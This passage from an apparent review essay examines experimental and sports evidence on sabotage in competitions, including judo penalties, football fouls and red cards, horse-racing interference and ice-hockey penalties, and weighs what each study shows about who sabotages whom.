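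The threat of unfair counts also discouraged work. The bonus raised average production from 13.7 envelopes to 14.8 when the other participants had no say in the result, but production fell to 12.3 when they did. In those sessions, only 60 per cent of participants expected an accurate count. After accounting for this expectation, the researchers found no remaining fall in quality-adjusted output compared with sessions without a bonus.

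### Sabotage for rank

Charness, Masclet and Villeval's *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2013) studied people who could not earn anything by doing better than others. The 585 students, recruited in Rennes and Lyon, worked in groups of three for ten rounds, with new partners each time. Each earned a fixed one euro per round for decoding numbers into letters. In most versions, participants saw how they ranked, and later partners could see how often they had come first or last. In the sabotage version, they could then pay 5 cents to take a point off either partner's score, which reduced only the saboteur's own earnings.

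In a typical round only 7 per cent of participants paid to sabotage, but 35 per cent did at least once in the ten rounds, and those who paid gave up a fifth of that round's wage on average. When the screen also showed a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey's hat for the worst, 14 per cent sabotaged in a typical round and 51 per cent at least once. The chance to sabotage also reduced the number of problems participants solved. Without medals and hats, they solved an average of 28.8 when they saw only the ranking and 25.5 when partners could also sabotage them.

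Participants in this experiment could sabotage either of two partners, and they attacked the one ranked immediately above them. The middle performer attacked the leader, while the lowest performer attacked the middle one and showed no significant tendency to attack the leader. People who were simply nasty would have attacked both partners equally, and people who most resented the best performer would have attacked the leader from either position. The pattern fits a contest in which every rank has value, as in the models with several prizes. If both lower-ranked members attack only the person above them, the leader attracts no more sabotage than the middle performer.

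The evidence that status was the motive is less complete. Charness and colleagues had no version in which participants could sabotage but could not see their rank, so some of the sabotage might have occurred without any ranking. The choice of victims and the effect of the medals and hats are better evidence for status than the total amount of sabotage. If status is enough to motivate sabotage, the standard remedy Lazear proposed, narrowing the prize spread, has limits. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that, on these results, people may keep sabotaging even when money doesn't depend on rank, as long as they can see the ranking.

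### When relative performance affects nothing

Engel and Simon (2025), in *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory*, removed the ranking as well. Their main study had 560 participants from a pool in Bonn, 89 per cent of them students. Participants received €5 for counting the ones in tables of ones and zeros, and most worked in anonymous pairs. In half the pairs, each member received an extra euro to keep or spend on sabotage, which lengthened the other's recorded time by one per cent for every cent spent.

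In one version of the experiment, relative performance had no effect on pay and neither partner would learn how the other had done, yet 23 per cent of participants paid to sabotage their partner. Engel and Simon repeated this version with 56 people who first had to pass a quiz on the rules, and 27 per cent paid to sabotage. When partners knew they would see each other's times, 32 per cent did, not significantly more than the original 23 per cent. A bonus of €2.50 for the faster partner raised the share to 56 per cent.

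The motives of the 23 per cent who chose sabotage are unclear. Only one partner's decision, chosen at random, took effect, so sabotage offered no protection from the other partner, though they may still have hoped to strike first. They may also have enjoyed doing harm, or taken the offer of sabotage as a sign that it was acceptable. Engel and Simon favour the idea that some people imagine a competition where none exists and feel better for having won it, but they say they cannot tell from their data. Participants decided before starting the task, so they cannot have been responding to a partner's success. Each also had only one possible victim, so their decisions provide no evidence of how people choose targets.

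Sabotage without a prize was a substantial part of the total in all three experiments that measured sabotage both with and without one. Harbring and Irlenbusch's workers sabotaged about half as much without a prize as with one, and Carpenter and colleagues' estimate is similar. Engel and Simon's participants spent 7.3 per cent of their extra euro on sabotage when nothing was at stake, about a third of the 23.1 per cent they spent when there was a bonus. The measures differ too much to average, and the prizes were small. Harm without gain also seems to depend on the setting. Carpenter and colleagues found none when there was no bonus, perhaps because participants would have had to lie about someone in the same room instead of paying for an option the experimenter offered.

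The experiments have mixed results on effort. When sabotage was possible, Engel and Simon's participants finished a task of roughly two and a half minutes about nine seconds faster. They had no feedback on how they were doing, so none of them could give up because they were behind, and working a little faster was their only defence against sabotage.

### Expecting to be sabotaged

People who expect sabotage may commit more of it themselves. Dato and Nieken tested this in *Gender Differences in Sabotage* (2018) with 384 students who competed in pairs, with a new opponent in each of five rounds. After five minutes of turning words into numbers, each student guessed how many points the opponent would take from them and was paid for accuracy. Each then chose to take between 0 and 70 points from the opponent. The winner received €9 more than the loser, and the cost of sabotage rose faster as students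 took more points.

Participants who expected to lose more points to sabotage also took more from their opponents, roughly 0.6 to 0.9 of a point for each additional point they expected to lose. In mixed groups where both scores were known, men took an average of 30 points and expected to lose 28, while women took 14 and expected to lose 19. In another version, participants first saw how much sabotage earlier players in their opponent's position had chosen. Men's sabotage then fell to 20 points, women's did not change significantly, and the gap between them was no longer significant.

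Dato and Nieken conclude that men sabotaged more because of what they expected of their opponents, not because of a stronger taste for competition. The figures only partly support this. Men's sabotage fell by 10 points between the two versions, but their average expectation fell by only 5, which would account for about 3 or 4 of those 10 points. The information may also have changed what they considered normal behaviour. Dato and Nieken also acknowledge that people who want to sabotage may predict the worst of others to excuse themselves.

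Some of this may be calculation rather than fear, since a contestant who expects to lose 20 points to sabotage needs 20 more to stay ahead. When Dato and Nieken asked participants how they would respond to each possible level of sabotage, those well ahead chose little against a peaceful opponent and more against an aggressive one, much as someone maximising their earnings would. But Charness and colleagues found that participants sabotaged more after being sabotaged in the previous round, even though they had new partners. They could have learnt to expect attacks and acted prudently, but anger could also explain it, as with the retaliation in Bonn.

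Dato and Nieken's contests had only two players, so they cannot show whom contestants choose to sabotage. When players knew both scores, they sabotaged most if the scores were within ten points of each other, and being ahead or behind made no clear difference. Players who were further behind often gave up on sabotage, with 61 per cent taking 10 points or fewer from their opponent, compared with 39 per cent of those equally far ahead.

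### What the motives predict about leaders

Strategy and envy can both make the best performers a target, and they can produce similar results, as Carpenter and colleagues' quality ratings show. The table shows how much participants marked down a rival's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, in sessions with a bonus, as implied by the researchers' estimates.

| Rival's output compared with the rater's | Ratings had no influence on the bonus | Ratings helped decide the bonus |
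|---|---|---|
| Four envelopes fewer | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Equal | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Four envelopes more | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Participants whose ratings had no influence could not have been acting strategically, yet they too rated equals and superiors more harshly than those behind them. Unfair ratings of strong performers alone therefore don't reveal which motive was responsible. The difference appears in how participants rated rivals who had outproduced them. When ratings mattered, the markdown kept growing with the rival's lead, but when ratings had no influence, participants treated a rival four envelopes ahead no worse than an equal. As with the envelope counts, some of this may come from slow workers marking down everyone.

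Researchers could better separate envy from other motives by shrinking the prize or making the lead safe, since envious rivals may keep sabotaging in either case. If contestants care about every rank, the leader would have one main attacker, the runner-up, however many others were competing.

A leader may sabotage rivals out of fear. Someone far ahead has no need to harm peaceful rivals, but has a reason to harm rivals who seem about to attack. If the leader sabotages them first and they retaliate, the leader will suffer more sabotage even if nobody envied the lead or planned to overturn it.

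## What do the rules of judo, football and horse racing reveal about who is sabotaged?

Nobody knows how well an attack that costs half a cent in a Bonn laboratory represents what people do when the prize matters to them. Sport offers a partial answer. The contestants are often professionals, officials record the rule-breaking they see, and governing bodies sometimes change the rules for everyone at once. As Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, hardly anyone records sabotage outside sport and the laboratory.

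### A free penalty in judo

A judo fight between adults lasts up to five minutes, but a perfectly executed throw, an ippon, wins it at once. In 2007 lesser throws earned a waza-ari, a yuko or a koka, in descending order. Minor infringements brought a penalty, which gave the opponent a score: a koka for the first, a yuko for the second and a waza-ari for the third. The fourth gave the opponent an ippon and so the fight. At the start of 2009 the International Judo Federation abolished the koka. The first penalty became a warning that gave the opponent no score, while later penalties gave the same scores as before.

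*Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) compared the last judo world championships under the old rules, in Rio de Janeiro in 2007, with the first under the new ones, in Rotterdam in 2009. The data covered 1,422 fights, or 2,844 performances by individual fighters.

| Penalties against a fighter | Opponent received, 2007 | Opponent received, 2009 | Share of fighters, 2007 | Share of fighters, 2009 |
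|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| One | Koka | Nothing | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Two or more | Yuko or better | Yuko or better | 10.0% | 30.3% |

The average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. Among fighters who were penalized, the first penalty came after 107 seconds on average, down from 139. Penalties at world championships had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so the rise did not continue an earlier trend.

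The bottom row of the table shows that the share of fighters with two or more penalties tripled. This is odd, because the second penalty was punished as heavily as before, so a fighter who weighed only the consequences should have stopped after the first, which no longer gave the opponent a score. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that a fighter who blocks illegally early on, because the first penalty is now harmless, has more of the fight left in which to be penalised again. The table also fits a simpler description. The share of fighters who incurred enough penalties to give their opponent a score was 33.7 per cent in 2007 and 30.3 per cent in 2009, a difference that could easily be chance. Fighters seem to have been about as willing to give away a score as before, and to have incurred the harmless penalty in addition.

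The referees may have changed their behaviour too. In 2007, penalising a first infringement gave the opponent a score, which could decide a world championship fight. In 2009 it brought only a warning, so referees may have penalised conduct they would once have let pass. That would also produce more penalties and earlier ones. Abolishing the koka removed the reward for the weakest throws, which may have made attacking less attractive compared with blocking. The fighters probably did respond to the lighter punishment, but it is hard to tell how much of the doubling in penalties was due to that response.

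Evidence on whether stricter rules and enforcement reduce sabotage is mixed. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, summarise research on North American ice hockey, where randomly chosen games had an extra referee. The number of recorded fouls did not fall, though players may still have fouled less if two referees caught a larger share of fouls. Del Corral and colleagues also cite a study of English football after a 1998 rule made a tackle from behind punishable by dismissal. Referees sent off no more players than before but issued more cautions, perhaps because players had switched to milder offences. *Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests* (2019), a study of European football, found that sanctions deterred every type of misconduct it examined.

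### More penalties against stronger opponents

To see who suffered, Balafoutas and colleagues used the world rankings to place each fighter on a scale from 0, for the lowest-ranked in a weight class at the championships, to 1, for the highest-ranked. They then estimated an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes that come in steps, here from no penalties to four. Its coefficients measure shifts in a fighter's underlying tendency to incur penalties:

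- 0.487 for meeting the highest-ranked opponent instead of the lowest-ranked;
- −0.181 for being the highest-ranked fighter instead of the lowest-ranked;
- 0.672 for fighting under the new rules.

These estimates are in units with no everyday meaning, but they can be roughly converted into the share of fighters who incurred a penalty. In 2007 that share was about a third overall. The estimates imply a share of about 25 per cent against the lowest-ranked opponent and a little over 40 per cent against the highest-ranked. A fighter's own ranking made less difference, with an implied share of about 37 per cent for the lowest-ranked fighter and 31 per cent for the highest-ranked.

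The model can separate the effect of a fighter's own strength from the effect of the opponent's strength because fighters of the same rank met opponents of different ranks. Fighters incurred more penalties when they were weaker and when their opponents were stronger, but the opponent's strength had the larger effect.

The rule change does not explain this pattern, because it made penalties less severe without changing the fighters' abilities. The link between penalties and an opponent's strength is therefore a correlation and may not be causal. It also did not change detectably when the rules changed. The coefficient for the opponent's ability rose from 0.422 in 2007 to 0.569 in 2009, and the one for a fighter's own ability went from −0.093 to −0.292, but both changes could be due to chance. The 2007 figure for own ability is not significant by itself, so most of the evidence that weaker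 fighters incur more penalties comes from 2009. When penalties became less severe, sabotage seems to have increased against all opponents rather than mainly against the best.

Two features of the competition could produce the correlation even if fighters were no more hostile to strong opponents. The organisers draw the starting positions at random, but after that winners meet winners, so later rounds bring both stronger opponents and higher stakes, and the estimates don't control for the round. They also don't control for the length of the fight. About 60 per cent of fights ended in an ippon, an immediate win, so someone who meets a weak opponent may win in a minute and have little time to incur penalties.

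It is also unclear whether the penalties measure sabotage. Kicking an opponent's arm to break a grip, or bending back a finger, would count under any definition. But referees also penalise an excessively defensive posture, a lack of fighting spirit and stepping out of the contest area. A fighter being driven backwards by a better opponent may do all three without aiming to harm anyone. Balafoutas and colleagues reply that such conduct hinders the opponent's attack and adds nothing to the fighter's own score, but the same is true of a legal block. They also surveyed spectators at a tournament in Amsterdam, who strongly disliked penalties. This shows that penalties spoil a fight, but doesn't explain why fighters incur them.

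This matters most for the result on strong opponents. Better fighters presumably attack more, and every attack forces the other person to defend, sometimes illegally. If so, the 0.487 partly reflects how often fighters were attacked. Evidence that fighters used forbidden tactics more often per attack against highly ranked opponents would make a much stronger case that they target strength. The judo study is good evidence that people use a forbidden tactic more when the penalty is lighter, but weaker evidence that they use it because the opponent is strong.

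Even a perfect count would leave target choice untouched. A judo fighter can harm only the person on the mat.

### Three points for a win

The judo federation changed the penalty for sabotage, whereas Spanish football changed the reward for winning. The league wanted to encourage attacking play, so from the 1995/96 season it awarded three points for a win instead of two. A draw still earned one point.

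The new system raised the stakes more for the leading team than for the trailing one. Under the old system, a team leading by one goal would lose one point if it conceded an equaliser, the difference between a win and a draw. Under the new one it would lose two. An equaliser still gained the trailing team one point, though it also brought a more valuable win within reach. Any new reason to foul therefore applied mainly to the leading team.

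Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful*, compared how teams' behaviour changed in the league with how it changed for the same teams in a competition where the incentives had stayed the same. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both competitions alike, such as a general shift in tactics. They found that teams attacked more, as the league had hoped, but also committed substantially more sabotage, with no net change in goals. Teams that were ahead became more conservative, fielding more defenders, scoring less and allowing their opponents fewer attempts. Attendance fell after the reform, and teams that sabotaged more drew smaller crowds when they played away.

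Garicano and Palacios-Huerta measured sabotage mainly by fouls and yellow cards, which are formal cautions. Del Corral and colleagues looked at red cards, a heavier penalty because the player is sent off and the team must finish the match with ten. They also objected that Garicano and Palacios-Huerta had used the 1994/95 and 1998/99 seasons, chosen to give teams time to adapt, because the rule on tackles from behind was in force by 1998/99. I would not give this objection much weight, since the comparison competition should have been subject to the same rule.

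Del Corral and colleagues studied the seasons immediately before and after the reform, when no other rules changed, and recorded the score at the time of each dismissal.

| State of the match for the offending team | Dismissals per match, 1994/95 | Dismissals per match, 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Ahead | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Dismissals of leading teams nearly doubled, while those of trailing teams fell. The pattern remained when del Corral and colleagues controlled for the teams, the referee, local rivalries and the time spent at each score. In the first season, a team was 2.1 percentage points less likely to have a player sent off during a spell in the lead than during a spell with the scores level. In the second, it was about half a percentage point more likely. Dismissals overall did not change significantly between the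 seasons, so a study that ignored the score would have missed the effect.

The rates imply only roughly 27 dismissals of leading teams in the first season and 60 in the second. The published significance tests deserve little weight because they treat each season as one cluster of related observations, and two clusters are far too few for that method. A cruder check that treats dismissals as independent events suggests that chance would rarely produce so large a rise among leading teams but could easily produce the fall among trailing ones. Stricter refereeing is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have increased dismissals of trailing teams too.

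So a larger prize led the team in front to sabotage the team behind more. This is close to the opposite of rivals sabotaging a leader, although trailing teams still had slightly more players sent off after the reform. The result fits the standard theory, in which contestants sabotage according to what they stand to gain or lose, not whether they are winning. Laboratory contestants also sabotaged more for a larger prize, but they all faced the same gap between the winner's and loser's prizes.

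Del Corral and colleagues found fewer dismissals when the gap in goals was larger, as one would expect if players foul less once the result is beyond doubt. After the reform there was also an additional rise in dismissals in the last ten minutes, whatever the score. A red card harms the team less then, because it plays with ten players for only a few minutes. The reform may therefore have had most effect when the punishment for sabotage was already light.

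### Does an early lead change what follows?

Some European football ties consist of two games, one at each team's ground, and the team with more goals in total usually goes through. In the later rounds the organisers draw lots to decide who plays at home first. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, used this draw to study how a lead affects a contest, with data on 573 such ties from 1955 to 2009. The home team won the first game 53 per cent of the time and lost it 21 per cent of the time, so the draw randomly gave one team a much better chance of an early lead.

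In theory, the leader may then try harder because it is closer to the prize, while the trailing team may lose heart, or gamble because it has nothing to lose. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach found no sign that an early lead helped a team beyond the goals themselves, and negligible effects of risk-taking. In later work on these ties, they added the prediction that leaders would use sabotage to protect their advantage, and again the expected effects did not appear.

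This is a useful warning against assuming that a lead must transform a contest, but it would not detect a moderate amount of sabotage. Suppose that leading after the first game lowered a team's chance of going through by 10 percentage points, because opponents fouled it more, and raised the trailing team's chance by the same amount. The team at home first leads in 53 per cent of ties and trails in 21 per cent, so its overall chance would fall by

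(0.53 − 0.21) × 10 = 3.2 percentage points

With 573 ties, luck alone typically moves the result by about 2 points in either direction, so the test could easily miss an effect of 3 points. It also measures wins rather than fouls, so if leaders tried harder and their opponents fouled them more, the two effects could cancel out.

### Levelling the field in horse racing

In a handicap race, better horses carry more weight, so that every runner has a similar chance. The standard model of a two-sided contest predicts that this will increase sabotage. Brown and Chowdhury (2016), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, tested this on 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012, about 60 per cent of them handicaps. The weights did make races more open, as the favourite won 41 per cent of ordinary races but 27.5 per cent of handicaps.

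Brown and Chowdhury measured sabotage by interference, such as one horse bumping another or forcing it off its line. They counted the 1,099 incidents in which stewards, the race officials who investigate interference, found a jockey guilty. Stewards did so in 0.46 per cent of rides in ordinary races and 0.68 per cent in handicaps, or about one case in every 25 ordinary races and one in every 15 handicaps. The odds of interference were 1.57 times as high in a handicap as in an ordinary race, after allowing for the type of race, the prize money, the number of runners and the horse's age and chances.

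Different jockeys might ride in different kinds of race, so Brown and Chowdhury also compared each jockey's rides in handicaps with the same jockey's rides in other races. The odds of interference were still nearly 1.5 times as high in handicaps. Rosenberg also found more interference in handicaps in British racing in 2019, in *Competition*.

Closeness explains part of this. Brown and Chowdhury used betting odds to calculate each horse's chance of winning, and measured how widely those chances varied within a race. Interference was more common when the chances were closer together, in both handicaps and ordinary races. They estimate that reducing the standard deviation of the chances by 0.05 raises the odds of interference by about 15 per cent. But controlling for closeness reduces the coefficient for handicaps only from 0.453 to 0.329, which leaves nearly three quarters of it unexplained.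 Betting odds may measure closeness imperfectly, or handicaps may differ from ordinary races in some other way.

Stewards may watch handicaps more carefully, a possibility Brown and Chowdhury say they cannot rule out. Evenly matched horses may also run closer together and so collide more. Brown and Chowdhury excluded incidents that the stewards judged accidental, which were slightly more common in handicaps. But their example of a guilty verdict is a jockey suspended for two days for "careless riding" after he let his horse drift to the right. Carelessness is not a deliberate attempt to harm a rival, and it does more damage in a crowded field. Some of the extra interference is therefore probably also due to exposure, in this case to other horses rather than to attacks.

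By contrast, sabotage fell when Chowdhury and colleagues levelled a laboratory contest by giving underdogs a head start. Their participants experienced the head start as a change and may have cared whether it was fair, whereas jockeys ride in handicaps every week. The results could also differ because the racing evidence measures sabotage by drifting to the right, which laboratory participants could not do.

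### Favourites as saboteurs

In racing, the horses with better chances of winning were more likely to commit interference. Brown and Chowdhury estimate that the odds of committing it were about 1.7 times as high for a horse with a 25 per cent chance of winning as for one with a 5 per cent chance. This is the reverse of the judo result, but the theory can account for both. A horse with almost no chance gains little from blocking one rival out of nine, while a losing judo fighter can still win with a single throw and so has a strong reason to stay in the match.

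In a handicap race, betting odds do not measure a horse's ability, because bettors see the weights before they bet. A strong horse carrying a heavy weight may have the same odds as a weak one carrying a light weight. Brown and Chowdhury therefore could not test their theory's prediction that handicapping increases sabotage more among weaker horses. The weights might make a test possible, since they reflect the officials' judgment of each horse relative to others in the same race.

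Interference appears to help the jockeys who commit it. Guilty jockeys finished 1.43 places higher, on average, than the betting had predicted, and Rosenberg's figure for 2019 is 0.863 places. Both figures may be too high, because some of these horses would have beaten their odds anyway. A horse that is running better than expected is more likely to be in contention at the finish, where interference is more likely and stewards have more reason to investigate it. Rosenberg also found that the top 5 per cent of jockeys were involved in interference 4.4 times as often as the average jockey, but leading jockeys get more rides and so have more chances to be involved.

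Racing has an advantage over judo and football for studying who attracts sabotage, because the average race has more than nine runners, so a jockey has several possible victims. Brown and Chowdhury identified the victims and found that they finished lower than the betting predicted, but did not test whether they were stronger than the horses left alone. Such a test would need to compare each victim with the other horses within reach at that moment, because a jockey can only interfere with a horse that is close by. Race footage could provide that comparison. If jockeys more often interfered with the more favoured of two neighbouring horses, that would be evidence that professionals with real money at stake choose their targets.

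## Do weaker and trailing football teams foul more?

Football provides far more data than judo or racing. A league match produces two or three dozen recorded fouls, and bookmakers' odds show how strong each side looked beforehand. Most researchers have used these records to study who commits the fouls. Their findings can help show whether underdogs sabotage more, but are little help in showing whether anyone singles out the strong, because each team has only one opponent to foul.

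### Why an underdog might foul

Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013), in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, begin with a model in which a team can play constructively or spoil the opponent's play, and doing more of one makes the other less worthwhile. In the model, better players gain more from constructive effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a little more energy put into constructive play adds 3 percentage points to a favourite's chance of winning but only 1 to an underdog's, while the same energy put into fouling adds 2 points for either. The favourite should then put the extra energy into constructive play and the underdog into fouling.

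They tested this on the top German league. An early version of the study, by Prinz and colleagues, covered 765 matches between 2005 and 2008 and compared the two teams' shares of successful tackles and of fouls. In the published study, favourites won more tackles fairly and underdogs committed more fouls, as the model predicts.

Clumsiness could also produce these two results. A tackle that would have won the ball becomes a foul if it comes a moment late. If underdogs have slower or less skilful defenders, they will win fewer tackles and commit more fouls even if they never foul on purpose. The model treats fair tackles and fouls as alternatives a team chooses between, but they can also be the good and bad outcomes of one attempt.

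### When the score changes

The score helps to separate the two explanations, because a defender doesn't become less skilful when the other side scores. If fouling changes with the score, some fouls probably depend on what the players stand to gain, or on their mood.

Deutscher and Schneemann (2017) studied this question in *The impact of intermediate information on sabotage in tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, using German matches from 2010 to 2013. Some later researchers cite the paper as finding that players receive fewer cards as the goal difference grows, while others cite it as finding more sabotage, especially by underdogs, when contestants differ more in performance. Both can be true if the first finding is about the score and the second is about ability.

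*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* (2023) examines team strength and the score separately in European football. Weaker teams committed more fouls, including more yellow-card fouls. Yellow cards were most frequent when one goal separated the teams, and both the leading and trailing teams fouled less as the gap widened.

The peak in cards at a one-goal difference partly matches Gürtler and Münster's prediction that rivals sabotage a leader who is within reach and stop once the lead is safe. But in their model the trailing rivals commit the sabotage, and the peak doesn't show which team earned the cards. The leading team may also foul to protect its lead, as leading teams in Spain seem to have done after the three-point rule was introduced.

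The same study found that one group, favourites who were losing badly in unequal matches, didn't ease off. They increased their unsporting behaviour more than losing underdogs did. This is hard to explain as strategy, since a team several goals down has little chance of winning whatever it does.

Bartling, Brandes and Schunk (2014), in *Expectations as Reference Points*, found something similar in minute-by-minute records of 8,232 German and English league matches. They called a team "behind expectations" when it was doing worse than the result bookmakers thought most likely. In practice this nearly always meant a favourite that was losing, or drawing after at least one goal each. An underdog could never be behind expectations, because bookmakers expected it to lose. At the same score and stage of a match, teams behind expectations received 14 per cent more cards per minute. A team averages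 about one card every 50 minutes, so a team that spent half an hour of every match behind expectations would receive only roughly one extra card every dozen matches.

Bartling and colleagues found that favourites that received more cards while doing worse than expected were less likely to improve the result. They argue that this counts against a strategic explanation, in which a favourite that is one goal down might have good reason to foul because it is strong enough to recover. They suggest instead that players under stress depart from what is best for the team. The evidence for this is suggestive at most, because a favourite having a bad day may collect cards and also fail to recover, without the cards causing the failure.

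Some of those cards had nothing to do with harming an opponent, because referees also show them for complaining, time-wasting and deliberate handball. *Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests* separates misconduct aimed at opponents from dissent aimed at the referee. Lower-ability teams were more likely to commit sabotage, while trailing teams and away teams were more likely to show dissent. If a study counts all cards together, trailing teams' dissent could therefore look like sabotage of the leading team.

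The "leader" in that title is the team captain, not the team that is ahead. Captains committed more sabotage in important matches and tended to challenge the referee right after a teammate was punished. The study examines captains as perpetrators, so it offers no evidence that leaders attract sabotage.

### The same player in different matches

Weak clubs may foul more because they employ rougher or clumsier players. Researchers can rule this out by comparing the same player's fouls when his team is the favourite and when it is the underdog. Grund and Hirsch (2026) did this in *Dirty Air, Dirty Play* for 2,037 outfield players in the German league between 2009 and 2024, using 71,710 records that each cover one player in one match. The average player committed about one foul per match.

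The study was mainly about air pollution, but its estimates also show how fouls vary with a team's chances. It uses betting odds to sort teams into five groups. The estimates allow for each player's usual behaviour, the team and season, the coach, the referee, the fixture, and the player's minutes and touches of the ball.

| Team's chance of winning minus the opponent's | Fouls compared with clear favourites | Change in fouls for each extra 10 micrograms of particles |
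|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite: above 40 points | – | −0.3% |
| Slight favourite: 11 to 40 points | +4.9% | +0.5% |
| Even: within 10 points | +3.9% | +0.9% |
| Slight underdog: −11 to −40 points | +4.2% | +0.7% |
| Clear underdog: below −40 points | +0.7% | +1.3% |

The middle column counts against the idea that underdogs foul more. Players on clear underdogs committed almost exactly as many fouls as players on clear favourites, and the groups in between committed more than either. The estimate is uncertain, and clear underdogs could commit anywhere from about 5 per cent fewer fouls than clear favourites to 7 per cent more. Grund and Hirsch also measured strength by squad value and by Elo ratings, which are calculated from past results. On these measures, clear underdogs committed slightly fewer fouls than clear favourites, though the difference may be due to chance.

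The higher figures in the middle fit the theory that sabotage is most worthwhile in close contests, but they are less certain. Only the figure for slight favourites is significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of the three differences is significant when squad value or Elo ratings replace the odds.

These results are compatible with those of Deutscher and colleagues. Weak teams may commit more fouls over a season because of who plays for them and how they play, while any one player behaves much the same whether the opponent is stronger or weaker. But the finding about individual players bears more directly on whether a strong opponent provokes sabotage, and it suggests that the opponent's strength makes little difference.

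### What dirty air adds

Ability usually varies with tactics, coaching and wealth, so it is hard to tell which of them causes fouls. Air pollution might change ability alone. Earlier studies of chess and e-sports found that fine particles in the air impair weaker competitors more than stronger ones. If the same holds in football, pollution widens the ability gap between teams without changing their squads or tactics. The league sets the time and place of matches, so players cannot avoid bad air.

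Grund and Hirsch estimated levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) and the finer PM2.5 at kick-off, using monitoring stations within 20 kilometres of each stadium. Each extra 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre was associated with 0.6 per cent more fouls, and the same increase in PM2.5 with 0.9 per cent more. The PM10 result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Moving from a match in the cleanest tenth to one in the dirtiest tenth would add about half a foul.

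Clear underdogs accounted for most of this effect. Their players committed 1.3 per cent more fouls for each additional 10 micrograms of PM10 and 2.5 per cent more for the same increase in PM2.5, while clear favourites showed no effect. Grund and Hirsch conclude that pollution affects weaker players more and that they foul to compensate.

The pattern is less clear-cut than the conclusion suggests. When squad value measures strength, slight favourites also foul more in dirty air, by 1.1 per cent for PM10. Almost the whole PM10 effect comes from matches above 50 micrograms, where players committed about 7 per cent more fouls than in the cleanest air. As a check, Grund and Hirsch replaced the stadium reading with one from the visiting team's own ground, which should have no effect on fouls. The estimate fell only from 0.64 to 0.54 per cent. It was no longer statistically significant, but the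 sample was also smaller, and the two grounds often share the same weather.

Even if the effect is real, it could again be clumsiness. Players who are short of breath or slow to react mistime tackles, so if pollution impairs weaker players more, they will mistime more of them. Grund and Hirsch reject aggression as the main cause because it should have affected favourites too and clearly increased yellow cards. Cards rose only slightly, and for PM2.5 the rise could easily be chance. But mistimed tackles would also lead struggling players to commit some extra minor fouls, without any plan to catch up.

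They also infer the wider gap in ability from other competitions and don't show that underdogs lost more heavily on polluted days. And the predicted effect of a wider gap depends on the model. In the model by Deutscher and colleagues, it encourages the underdog to foul, but in the simple two-person contest discussed earlier, it reduces sabotage on both sides. It would help to know when the extra fouls occurred. If they mostly stopped promising attacks, strategy would explain them better than breathlessness.

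### Effort or sabotage? The case of ice hockey

In ice hockey, a player who trips or hooks an opponent usually spends two minutes off the ice while the team plays with one fewer player. In *Incentive Effects in Asymmetric Tournaments*, Nieken and Stegh (2010) counted these penalties in 1,197 German league games and found an average of almost 15 per game. They treated the penalties as a sign of effort rather than sabotage, reasoning that players who try harder break more rules. According to Nieken and Stegh, three of the four researchers behind the football study had done the same with German football in 2008.

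So the same kind of offence has served as evidence of hard work in one study and of sabotage in another. Players foul both when trying to win the ball and when trying to stop an opponent who has it, and the official record usually doesn't distinguish the two.

There were fewer penalties in games between more unequal teams. Nieken and Stegh estimate that favourites with a 40-percentage-point advantage in their chance of winning incurred about 12 per cent fewer penalties than in an even game. Underdogs' penalties did not change significantly. In *Heterogeneous Contestants and the Intensity of Tournaments*, Berger and Nieken (2016) likewise found that German handball matches were less intense when the teams were unequal.

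This suggests that the football results could reflect favourites relaxing rather than underdogs sabotaging, because Prinz and colleagues measured each team's share of the fouls. If two hockey teams start from seven penalties each and the favourite's total falls by 12 per cent, the underdog's share rises from 50 to 53 per cent, even though it still takes seven penalties. Prinz and colleagues also described unequal matches as less intense in their early results, which is consistent with favourites relaxing.

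Nieken and Stegh report that favourites eased off only when playing at home, but the evidence for that distinction is weak. The estimate for visiting favourites was at least as large, but it was based on 288 games, compared with 906 for home favourites, and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The score affected penalties differently in hockey than in football. In the second of three periods, games with a gap of one or two goals had about 8 per cent fewer penalties than tied games. In the last period, though, games with a gap of three or four goals had 12 per cent more penalties than tied games, and games with a gap of five or more had 34 per cent more. A team that far behind almost never wins, so if players sabotaged only to win, penalties should have fallen.

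Nieken and Stegh suggest several reasons. The losing side may be frustrated. It may also want to limit the damage, because goals can decide the final ranking of teams level on points, and individual defenders may want to protect their own records. Or the leading side's forwards may keep attacking to improve their scoring figures, which leads to more fouls by defenders. The estimates combine both teams' penalties, so we can't tell from them which side was responsible. A penalty also does little harm when the game is already lost, much as a late red card did little harm to Spanish teams.

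Nieken and Stegh also looked for an effect of the stakes. Each team played 56 games in the second season instead of 52, so each game counted for slightly less, and penalties fell by about 10 per cent. But penalties fell further in the third season, when the number of games returned to 52, so a general decline explains the pattern better than the stakes do. Fouls in German football also declined, from over 34 per match in 2009/10 to just over 22 in 2023/24. Studies that compare seasons need to remove such trends.

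### How good a measure is a foul?

Possession is probably the largest source of error, because better teams tend to have the ball for longer and so spend less time defending. If the favourite has the ball for 58 per cent of the time and both teams foul at the same rate per minute without it, the underdog will commit 38 per cent more fouls. That gap is many times larger than the differences between the groups in Grund and Hirsch's study.

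Grund and Hirsch control for how often each player touches the ball, but not for how long the opponents have it. Players on clear underdogs committed about as many fouls as players on favourites. But underdogs probably spend more of the match defending, which gives them more chances to foul, so they may have fouled less per chance.

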